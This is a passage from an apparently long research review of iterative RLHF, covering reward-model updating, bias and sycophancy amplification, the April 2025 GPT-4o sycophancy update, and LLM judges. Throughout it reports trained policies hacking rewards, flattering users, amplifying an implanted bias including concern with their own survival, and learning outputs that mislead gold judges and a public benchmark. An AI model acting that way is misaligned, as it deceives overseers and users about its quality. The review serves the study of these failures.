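Wolf and colleagues justify their small policy partly by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size made little difference but tested only two sizes. Bai and colleagues warn more generally against extrapolating from small models. In their experiments, RLHF lowered small models' scores on many standard tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters kept or improved theirs.

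The benefit of updating the reward model does hold for larger policies. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They collected no new labels. After each stage of 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model on the original pairs, multiplying each pair's influence by

weight = probability of both answers under current policy / probability of both answers under starting policy

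Pairs that the current policy would still write therefore count for more. The raw ratios vary enormously, so in practice the researchers raised each one to the power of 0.001 to reduce the variation. They did not reset the policy between stages. The table gives the percentage of the policy's summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries.

| Starting model | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
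|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

Most of these gains also shrink after the second stage. In a longer run with the 1-billion-parameter model, the fourth stage raised the figure from 71.7 to 74.4 per cent and the fifth only to 74.9. The levelling off that Wolf and colleagues saw is therefore not limited to their small policy, although only the smallest model in the table was run with more than one random seed. On general chatbot questions, the gains were only about three to four percentage points.

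The case for always restarting is weaker at these sizes, because Ackermann and colleagues' policies kept improving when training continued through several stages. Their conditions were more favourable, with about 278,000 preference pairs and most reward models as large as the policy. Their KL coefficient was 0.05 or 0.1, at least 500 times that of Wolf and colleagues, though the two sets of rewards may not be on the same scale. Continuing seems to fail when a policy has already collapsed. Wolf and colleagues recommend stopping early when not restarting, and their interpolated policies improved considerably with the larger reward model.

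Much of the gain in the continued runs came from updating the reference policy for the KL penalty rather than from updating the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues made the current policy the new reference at each stage, as in *DeepSeekMath*. In a single run with the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary training reached 59.6 per cent, and the full method with three stages reached 71.7. Changing only the reference raised the result to 67.5, about two-thirds of the full improvement.

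The size of the reward model may matter more than that of the policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists updating the judge along with the policy as an important remedy for reward hacking. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that it can also reinforce the judge's errors. Ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed and ignores how the policy's answers will change the next one. They add a correction for this effect, which in a simplified case is

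correction = −(judge's score − true value) × (sensitivity of the score to retraining)²

The correction is negative for an answer that the reward model overrates, because retraining on that answer would lower the answer's score. A policy trained with the correction avoids such answers, while an ordinary policy learns to produce them in every round. If the labels are correct, a reward model that is flexible enough can learn from these answers. A reward model too small to represent the true preferences can't fit all the labels, and may keep making errors that the next policy can exploit.

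In a simulation with a small neural network as the judge, the ordinary policy approached the best solution and then drifted away from it. A judge with more capacity substantially improved the result. Gauthier and colleagues also ran 500 rounds with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and a reward model in which only the final layer could change. On 817 test questions, a policy trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 63 per cent of the comparisons that had a clear winner. This version of the correction had an advantage because it used the gold model's preferences to choose among the policy's answers. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model won 55 per cent. The corrected policies ended up better than the ordinary one, but these results don't establish that the ordinary policy got worse over the rounds.

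Wolf and colleagues got improvements even with a 70-million-parameter reward model, so a small judge does not make collapse inevitable. Unlike the neural-network simulation, their most successful variant restarted the policy every round and kept all the old comparisons, and both differences probably helped. The simulated judge trained on only the 50 most recent examples.

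## Whether a bias grows from round to round

New preference data correct a reward model's errors only if the labels reveal them. A bias toward a trait that occurs mostly in good answers can go uncorrected. Raters choose those answers for their quality, but a label records only which answer won, so the reward model may learn to reward the trait too. The policy then produces the trait more often, and its answers become the data for the next round.

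### A keyword that comes with good answers

*Alignment Tampering* built a policy with such a trait, the habit of using the word "AI", by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. For questions containing the phrase "can you", half of these answers were accurate, safe and full of the word "AI". The other half were unhelpful or harmful and did not contain it. The resulting policy used the word in 42.4 per cent of its answers to such questions and in 11.8 per cent of its answers to others.

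The policy next wrote four answers to each of 5,120 questions. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.2 per cent of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 per cent. When GPT-4.1 compared otherwise similar answers, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself. Twenty crowdworkers who labelled 1,000 questions in the same way produced a similar imbalance, 36.1 against 1.3 per cent.

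A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's pairs favoured the word "AI", giving the version that contained it the higher score in 76.9 per cent of comparisons between answers with similar content. PPO against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4 to 100 per cent, and GPT-4.1 also preferred the new answers to the old ones more and more often.

Further tests suggest that the link with quality causes the growth. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share of "AI" from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent when answers with the word were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when both kinds were about equally good. Four public reward models that scored the word lower in matched answers still increased its share, because they picked the better answers and those contained it. An unbiased judge therefore does not prevent this kind of drift. Best-of-n sampling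 also amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, claims that one sex is superior, and a concern with the model's own survival.

The researchers deliberately built the link between bias and quality into the policy, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces one. The main experiment also used an extreme difference in quality, although the test with slightly better answers shows that a small difference is enough.

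### Five rounds with the keyword

They then ran five rounds of the loop that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues, keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the policy each time. The best policy from each round answered 2,560 new questions to provide the additional pairs.

In the second and third rounds, the share of the policy's answers containing the word rose towards 100 per cent about as fast as in the first. It rose more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth. The policy's win rate against the starting model also rose more slowly in the fifth round. The table shows how the accumulated preference data changed, as percentages of all pairs.

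| Which answer contains "AI" | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.2 | 28.5 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 16.9 |
| Both | 3.1 | 34.4 | 49.7 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| Neither | 55.6 | 37.0 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 18.6 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

After the first round nearly every answer contained the word, so in about 97 per cent of the pairs added for the second round, both answers had it. A reward model can't learn from such a pair that having the word is better than not having it. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the falling share of pairs in which only the preferred answer has the word.

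However, the number of those pairs rose from about 2,110 to about 2,590, while the number with the opposite pattern stayed near six. In a separate test, mixing 5 per cent of such pairs into ordinary preference data was enough for best-of-n sampling to amplify the word about as much as it had with the original data. The falling share is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The pairs with the word on both sides may also have trained the reward model to penalise overuse, since GPT-4.1 preferred answers without it, but the researchers did not test this.

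This experiment can't show whether a bias builds up gradually, because the word already appeared in almost every answer in the first round. But a bias that strong can weaken in later rounds, with some loss of quality. Reward models designed to resist reward hacking showed a similar trade-off. With two of them, the word appeared in at most 59 and 67 per cent of answers, but the policies reached win rates of only 64 and 70 per cent. With a third, the word's share reached 100 per cent and the win rate was above 90 per cent.

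### When optimisation increases agreement with the user

Sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's mistaken belief, matters more than a keyword, which is easy to count but mostly harmless. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which optimisation increases sycophancy.

They analyse the policy that training with a KL penalty would produce if it optimised perfectly. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(s × score) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Here s is the strength of optimisation, equal to 1/β for a penalty with coefficient β. Agreement increases if, among the starting policy's answers, agreeing with the user has a positive covariance with exp(s × score). If every answer either agrees with the user or corrects the mistake, the result is

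new share agreeing = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ is the average of exp(s × score) over those answers, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose 30 per cent of the starting policy's answers agree with the user, and the reward model scores these answers 1 and corrections 0. With s = 1, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 1, so the share of agreeing answers rises to 0.816 / (0.816 + 0.7), or 54 per cent. If the starting share were 1 per cent, it would rise to only 2.7 per cent. Training therefore has less bias to amplify in a model that rarely gives in to the user at the start.

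When optimisation is weak, comparing the two average scores is enough to predict the direction of change. Stronger optimisation gives rare, very high scores more influence. If 5 per cent of the corrections in the same example score 4 instead of 0, the corrections' average score is still only 0.2. With s = 0.5, agreement rises from 30 to 35 per cent, but with s = 1, the few high-scoring corrections have enough influence that agreement falls to 24 per cent instead.

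Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average scores to the raters. With unlimited data and a correctly specified reward model, this difference equals the average log-odds of raters preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Raters can therefore choose the agreeing answer most of the time without producing a biased reward, if they overwhelmingly prefer the correcting answer in a few cases.

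To see how common the condition is, the researchers took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling made another policy more sycophantic as n grew, and on the rest it made that policy less sycophantic. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so some of the difference in scores may reflect style.

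They also derive the smallest correction that would keep agreement at its starting level, which is to subtract log(m₁/m₀)/s from the score of every agreeing answer. In the first example, this is exactly one point. They did not test the correction in training, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs.

The formula for one round also implies what would happen over several rounds with an unchanged reward model. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and uses it as the new reference, the exponents add up. In the first example, agreement would rise from 30 per cent to 54, 76 and then 90 per cent. If each round restarts from the original policy, agreement would reach 54 per cent every time.

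### Seven traits, passed from model to model

An experiment without a reward model produced the same contrast between continuing and restarting. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) asked whether a trait becomes stronger when each model learns from its predecessor's output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

They gave an initial model one of seven traits by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples:

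- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, which they taught with risky financial advice
- hopelessness
- superstitious optimism, which they call "lucky"
- sycophancy
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares
- misanthropy

The seeded model then generated training data for the next model, and so on. GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, scoring the strength of the trait and the coherence of the answers from 1 to 100. These ratings did not affect training. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the trait score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

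Two of the three training methods were plain imitation. In one, chat models with 4 and 70 billion parameters learned from the previous model's answers to requests for advice. In the other, models with 1 to 32 billion parameters learned from documents the previous model had written. Each round normally restarted from the initial model, which did not have the trait.

Traits mostly stayed level or faded. They grew in only 12 of the 270 document runs. Among the chat models, the lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. Larger datasets made traits more stable without making them stronger, and in one test the bliss trait persisted for 20 rounds.

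Roe and colleagues then repeated chat runs whose settings had produced amplification. When they kept the same seeded model and used new random seeds for the later rounds, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait, and 36 of those 43 were runs on hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, only 1 of 170 did. That lower count partly reflects failed seeding, because many of the retrained models had barely acquired the trait.

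Where imitation did amplify a trait, the answers usually became incoherent. Lucky models ended up producing strings of emojis, and hopeless ones repeated apologies. However, sycophantic models stayed fluent and praised plans such as stopping medication.

Amplification was common with the third method, DPO. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. When each round continued from the previous model's weights, the lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew. Coherence ratings mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the initial model, the growth largely disappeared. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the trait stopped growing after the second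 round.

Continuing from the previous round's weights was not enough by itself to make a bias grow. Roe and colleagues also did this with the document method and found no clear amplification. Training on hopeless chat answers gave similarly erratic results whether each round continued from the previous weights or restarted.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether training favours the trait. Plain imitation copies the previous model's answers without ranking them, so it does not push the trait above its level in the data. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, this corresponds to equal scores for all answers, which leave the share of answers with the trait unchanged. By contrast, GPT-4.1's rankings in *Alignment Tampering* and the DPO pairs of Roe and colleagues both favoured answers with the trait.

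Restarting also meant different things in the two experiments. Roe and colleagues restarted from a model that had never had the trait, so the model had to learn the trait again from the data in each round. *Alignment Tampering* restarted the policy in its five rounds from a model that already linked the word "AI" with quality. Restarting therefore removes a bias from the policy only if the starting model is free of it.

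Even a clean starting model can pick up a bias from old preference data. *Alignment Tampering* trained reward models on the biased pairs and used them on policies that had no link between the word "AI" and quality. The share of answers containing the word rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. These increases are much smaller than the one from 19.4 to 100 per cent, but they occurred within a single round.

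The keyword experiment also began with far more preference pairs (5,120) than the DPO runs mostly used per round (40 to 160). Roe and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger and more varied datasets. Their findings are good evidence against the idea that every trait keeps growing once models train on their own output, but they don't rule out amplification when raters or a judge consistently favour answers with a particular trait.

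### One reward, two starting models

The researchers chose the traits in these experiments. A small experiment described on an online forum shows what a policy may add when the reward leaves something unspecified. The experimenter used GRPO with about 200 questions about identity to train instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B not to identify as an AI. GPT-5.4-mini was the judge for both models. The reward gave a weight of 60 per cent to avoiding references to being an AI, 20 per cent to engaging answers and 20 per cent to a coherent identity, but it did not specify who the model should be instead.

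| Question | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A Catholic woman, usually an American immigrant or a child of immigrants | A different working-class, outdoorsy American each time |
| Its ordinary day | Still the same woman, Maria | A park ranger called Emily |
| What it is if not human | A house cat | Various wild animals |
| What sort of artificial being it is | Still Maria | A person with cybernetic implants |

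Both models also changed how they answered 40 political and social questions that were not about identity. According to the same judge, their answers became more direct, and their positions moved in a progressive direction on most topics.

The starting model is the obvious explanation for the different personas, since the judge, reward and questions were the same, but the evidence is weak because each model's results come from one training run. Sampling many answers from that run does not show whether a second run would produce Maria again. Some of the personas' detail probably comes from the reward for engaging answers, since the models tended to give flat denials before the experimenter added it. The experiment had only one round, so it shows drift during training but not whether the personas would strengthen if their answers became new training data.

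A habit in OpenAI's products passed into a later model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in references to goblins and similar creatures to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins in them.

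OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was told to be nerdy, but during training the creature words also became more common without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. Developers also reused model answers as fine-tuning examples, and many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained creature words. GPT-5.5 used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the nerdy personality. This is compatible with the weak effects of imitation that Roe and colleagues found, because the reward had made the habit common before developers reused the answers.

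### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, became more sycophantic when OpenAI updated it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combines several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

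The condition from Shapira and colleagues shows how changing the weights could have this effect even if each signal stayed the same. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores corrections one point higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement two points higher. With weights of 80 and 20 per cent, corrections lead by 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60 and 40 per cent, agreement leads by 0.2 points, and weak optimisation would start to increase agreement.

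OpenAI's tests before the release did not detect the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Those trials relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had been used as a reward, so they were a poor independent check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

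This was a single update, so it is evidence that a new mix of rewards can make a deployed model more sycophantic, but not that sycophancy grows over successive rounds. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report the signals' weights or any measurement of sycophancy before and after the change.

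## Quality judges scoring from 0 to 9, tried on three starting models

OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update were weak partly because they relied on the same kind of user ratings as the reward. Liu and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that more independent checks can fail too. Their policies received high scores from a gold judge many times larger than the training judge. One policy also scored well on a public benchmark with a different judge, although that policy had not learned to give better answers.

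The experiment used requests without checkable answers, such as essays and advice. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring works better for training than one that gives only a score. Reasoning judges had done better on tests with fixed sets of answers, but nobody had systematically compared the two in policy training.

### How the judges learned to score

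The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length about each answer, then gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Its instructions put precise compliance with the request first, followed by qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Smaller judges built on Qwen3 were trained on about 164,000 scored examples, with answers from a range of other models.

Non-reasoning judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to output the score alone. Reasoning judges cost more to train and run, so the largest had 8 billion. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score, a method called distillation. GRPO then trained them further with the reward

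reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

The largest possible error is nine points, so dividing the squared error by 81 keeps this reward between 0 and 1. An error of three points gives 0.89. The GRPO stage mainly improved the format of the judges' outputs. It reduced the share that were malformed, for example by endless repetition, from 5–10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

To measure how closely each judge matched the gold judge, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

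alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For scores on a scale, alpha measures disagreement as the average squared difference between scores. Alpha is multiplied by 100 here, so identical scores give 100 and agreement no better than chance gives 0. On 738 answers held back from training, the trained judges reached an alpha of about 83 to 89. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached only 42 when judging without reasoning. Training also removed most of the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges.

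### The expected-score reward

The three starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They were trained with GRPO on about 117,000 new requests, with eight answers per request, for up to 1,200 steps. With a reasoning judge, a full run took about 120 hours on 64 Nvidia A100 processors, half of which only ran the judge.

The reward was the judge's expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 70 per cent chance of scoring 7 and a 30 per cent chance of scoring 8, and another a 70 per cent chance of 7 and a 30 per cent chance of 6. Their expected scores are 7.3 and 6.7, so GRPO can learn from the difference. It could not if the reward were the most probable whole-number score, which is 7 for both. However, GRPO with expected scores keeps changing the policy even after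 all the policy's answers score close to 9, when the remaining differences may have little to do with quality.

### Judges that give only a score

Most policies trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually received its top score of 9. The gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 held-out requests throughout training, and those scores had fallen sharply by the end. Every policy showed severe reward hacking, whatever the starting model or the size of the judge. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as Gao and colleagues had found with larger reward models.

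A KL penalty did not prevent the fall either. Liu and colleagues trained Llama against the 14-billion-parameter judge with four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy hacked the reward in much the same way each time. In the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, the weakest of five penalties gave the highest gold rating. But the runs in that comparison lasted only about 260 steps, so they may have ended before the gold rating could fall.

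Liu and colleagues next tried rubrics, lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each request. The 14-billion-parameter judge used them both during its own training and when scoring the policies. Its agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still hacked the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues used the rubric itself as the reward. They compared GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge and checked both against their panel of three models. On science questions, the panel unanimously rejected 63 per cent of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, and this share rose to 75 per cent during training. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 19 and 28 per cent.

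GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors, but the two judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In 36 per cent of the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related but different claim.

Training with the stronger judge did not guarantee better answers, because the rubrics left out some faults. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the starting model. Training had made the policy's answers more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The researchers suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, which encourages longer answers with more claims.

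Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly ignoring 30 or 50 per cent of a question's criteria at each step and scoring all the answers to that question on the rest. A policy can then no longer rely on one easy criterion, such as "well-organized", to earn a reward every time.

GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the gold judge. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, the gold score peaked near step 200, then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 points when half the criteria were ignored. The peaks were similar, so ignoring half the criteria slowed the decline without preventing it.

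Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the gold score further.

### Judges that reason first

Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The policies again received nearly the highest possible score from the training judge, but this time their gold scores rose too. The gold scores rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested to Liu and colleagues that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. Runs of 150 to 250 steps, the length Wang used with judges of correctness, would have ended well before the rise sped up.

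Reasoning alone did not produce this result. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores peaked higher than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but still declined later. Policies trained against the original Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without any training on gold scores, quickly scored higher with that judge but improved only slightly according to gpt-oss-120b.

### A gold judge and a public benchmark misled together

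Liu and colleagues then read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had learned to produce outputs that mislead judges instead of answering requests better, and it did so consistently in these examples.

The gold judge was already instructed to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers revised the instructions several times and added rules aimed at this particular behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

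The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses a different judge from the one in training and takes its requests from a different source. The judge, GPT-4.1, compares two answers instead of scoring one. The score is the percentage of comparisons a model wins against a fixed baseline, after an adjustment for style. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative-writing requests and o3-mini for the 500 hard prompts, such as programming and mathematics problems.

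| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, judge that compares answers | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, judge that scores from 0 to 9 | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.5 | 9.2 |

An 8-billion-parameter policy reached 89.6 per cent in creative writing, ranking just above DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. The policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach this level. Liu and colleagues suppose that the starting model explains the difference, but they did not test why. Policies that misled one judge therefore did not always mislead another.

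The Llama policy in the second row of the table was trained in a further experiment, where 8-billion-parameter judges chose the better of two answers. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers to the same request that it beat. The average reward across these answers is always one half, so the researchers tracked progress by comparing the policy with GPT-4o. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with single scores.

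The same contrast appeared when the judges compared responses. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge's choices 90.0 per cent of the time, and the policy trained against it hacked the reward. The reasoning judge agreed 94.8 per cent of the time, and its policy scored high with the gold judge, again by misleading the gold judge. On Arena-Hard, this policy did almost as well as o3 on both creative writing and hard prompts. Without the adjustment for style, it won 99.2 per cent of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2 per cent on hard prompts.

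These results limit what we can conclude from a gold judge's scores. Yang and colleagues argue that a gold judge with a fixed bias can't cause a false alarm, because the bias shifts all its scores equally and can't make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. They acknowledge that the argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes. Those errors did change in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and the change hid reward hacking that a stable gold judge would have revealed.

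### Distillation and reasoning effort

Liu and colleagues varied the training of the reasoning judges to find out why policies trained with them scored so well with the gold judge. In one variation, they skipped distillation and trained the judges with GRPO alone. These judges still reasoned before scoring, but they had never seen the gold judge's reasoning. In another, they distilled from shorter reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b set to low or medium effort. The resulting judges wrote an average of 43 tokens before scoring at low effort and 200 at medium, compared with 982 at high effort.

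| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result according to gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
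| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | High scores |

Agreement on fixed answers did not predict the result. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet its policies hacked the reward. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO alone and the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge had almost the same agreement, but their policies had opposite results.

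Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning and enough effort of its own, and that supervising a judge's reasoning may matter more than supervising its scores. However, the policies with high gold scores were the ones that had learned to mislead the gold judge. The comparison therefore shows which training judges lead to high gold scores, but it can't show which lead to better answers.

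A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so outputs that mislead the copy would be more likely to mislead the original. This would explain why distillation mattered so much, but the experiment did not test it directly. A developer who relies on the gold judge could be worse off than with a non-reasoning judge, where the falling gold score at least warns of the problem.

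### Why agreement on fixed answers predicts so little

One reason is that Liu and colleagues measured agreement on answers from a pool of other models, while during training the judge scores only what the current policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that accuracy measured on other models' answers can be misleading for this reason. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its scores were a good guide for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it concluded that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

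Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch, but in the opposite direction. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only judges of every size tested. However, policies trained against the verdict-only judges reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge saved partway through its own training, with 79.2 per cent accuracy, was also better for training policies than its more accurate final version, with 82.3 per cent.

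The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, and the judges that Liu and colleagues trained that way also led to reward hacking. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge also gave only a verdict, while Liu and colleagues' gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned first. In both studies, the highest gold scores usually came from training judges that worked the same way as the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their verdict-only judges and gold model may share preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models, which would inflate the advantage.

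Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, looked for a better predictor in the reasons that judges give. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but its stated reason is that the bullet points are easier to read. A test that checks only verdicts would count this as a success, but a policy trained with such a judge could learn to add bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

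Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on separate tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

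Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if the judge's reasons for it were also sound. Across the judges they tested, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' average results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. They tested only a small number of judges, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them.

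Rewarding judges only for correct verdicts sometimes made their reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons grew from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. When the reward also required sound reasons, accuracy reached 76.3 per cent and the share with unsound reasons fell to 29.2 per cent.

The judge trained in this way also produced the best policy, whose average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 61.7. The whole gain came from the three benchmarks on which language models grade open-ended answers, including Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. On the five with checkable answers, which cover mathematics, science, programming and precise instructions, the policy scored slightly lower than before training. These results do not show that the policy misled the graders, since training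 may well improve conversation without improving mathematics. But given the results of Liu and colleagues, people should confirm a gain that appears only with model graders.

### Simpler hacks in simulated conversation

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, included people in the evaluation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge, another copy of the same model, compared each prediction with the real reply and gave two scores from 0 to 1, one for how closely the meaning matched and one for how much of the real reply's information the prediction contained. The reward was the sum of the two scores.

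The policies exploited this judge in simple ways. They wrote very long replies, repeated earlier turns word for word and kept confirming details the other speaker had already given. They were excessively polite, asked needless questions and sometimes put several possible replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these behaviors with filters and added a reward based on length, but other hacks then appeared.

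Two measures outside the loop showed that the policies had become worse at the task. The first was the average log-probability that a policy gave to the real human replies (closer to zero is better). The second was a blind comparison in which two people compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones and chose the more appropriate reply.

| Model | Judge's reward late in training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
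|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained with the judge | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Trained with the judge, policy reasons first | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |

The log-probability alone is weak evidence, because a policy can give good replies that differ from the recorded ones. The human comparisons are stronger evidence, since neither judge-trained policy won any.

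In this experiment it was the policy that reasoned, and this made the hacking worse when the reward came from the judge. Reasoning helped when the reward was the log-probability of the real reply. A policy trained that way reached −1.24 and won 49.75 per cent of its comparisons, so people found its replies about as appropriate as the real ones.

The judge was weak, with only 3 billion parameters, although it could see the real reply. Gandhi and colleagues report that the same hacks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use as the training judge. They did not train a policy against Opus 4.5, so they could not tell whether longer training would have found other outputs that mislead it.

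## A model trained on its own verdicts

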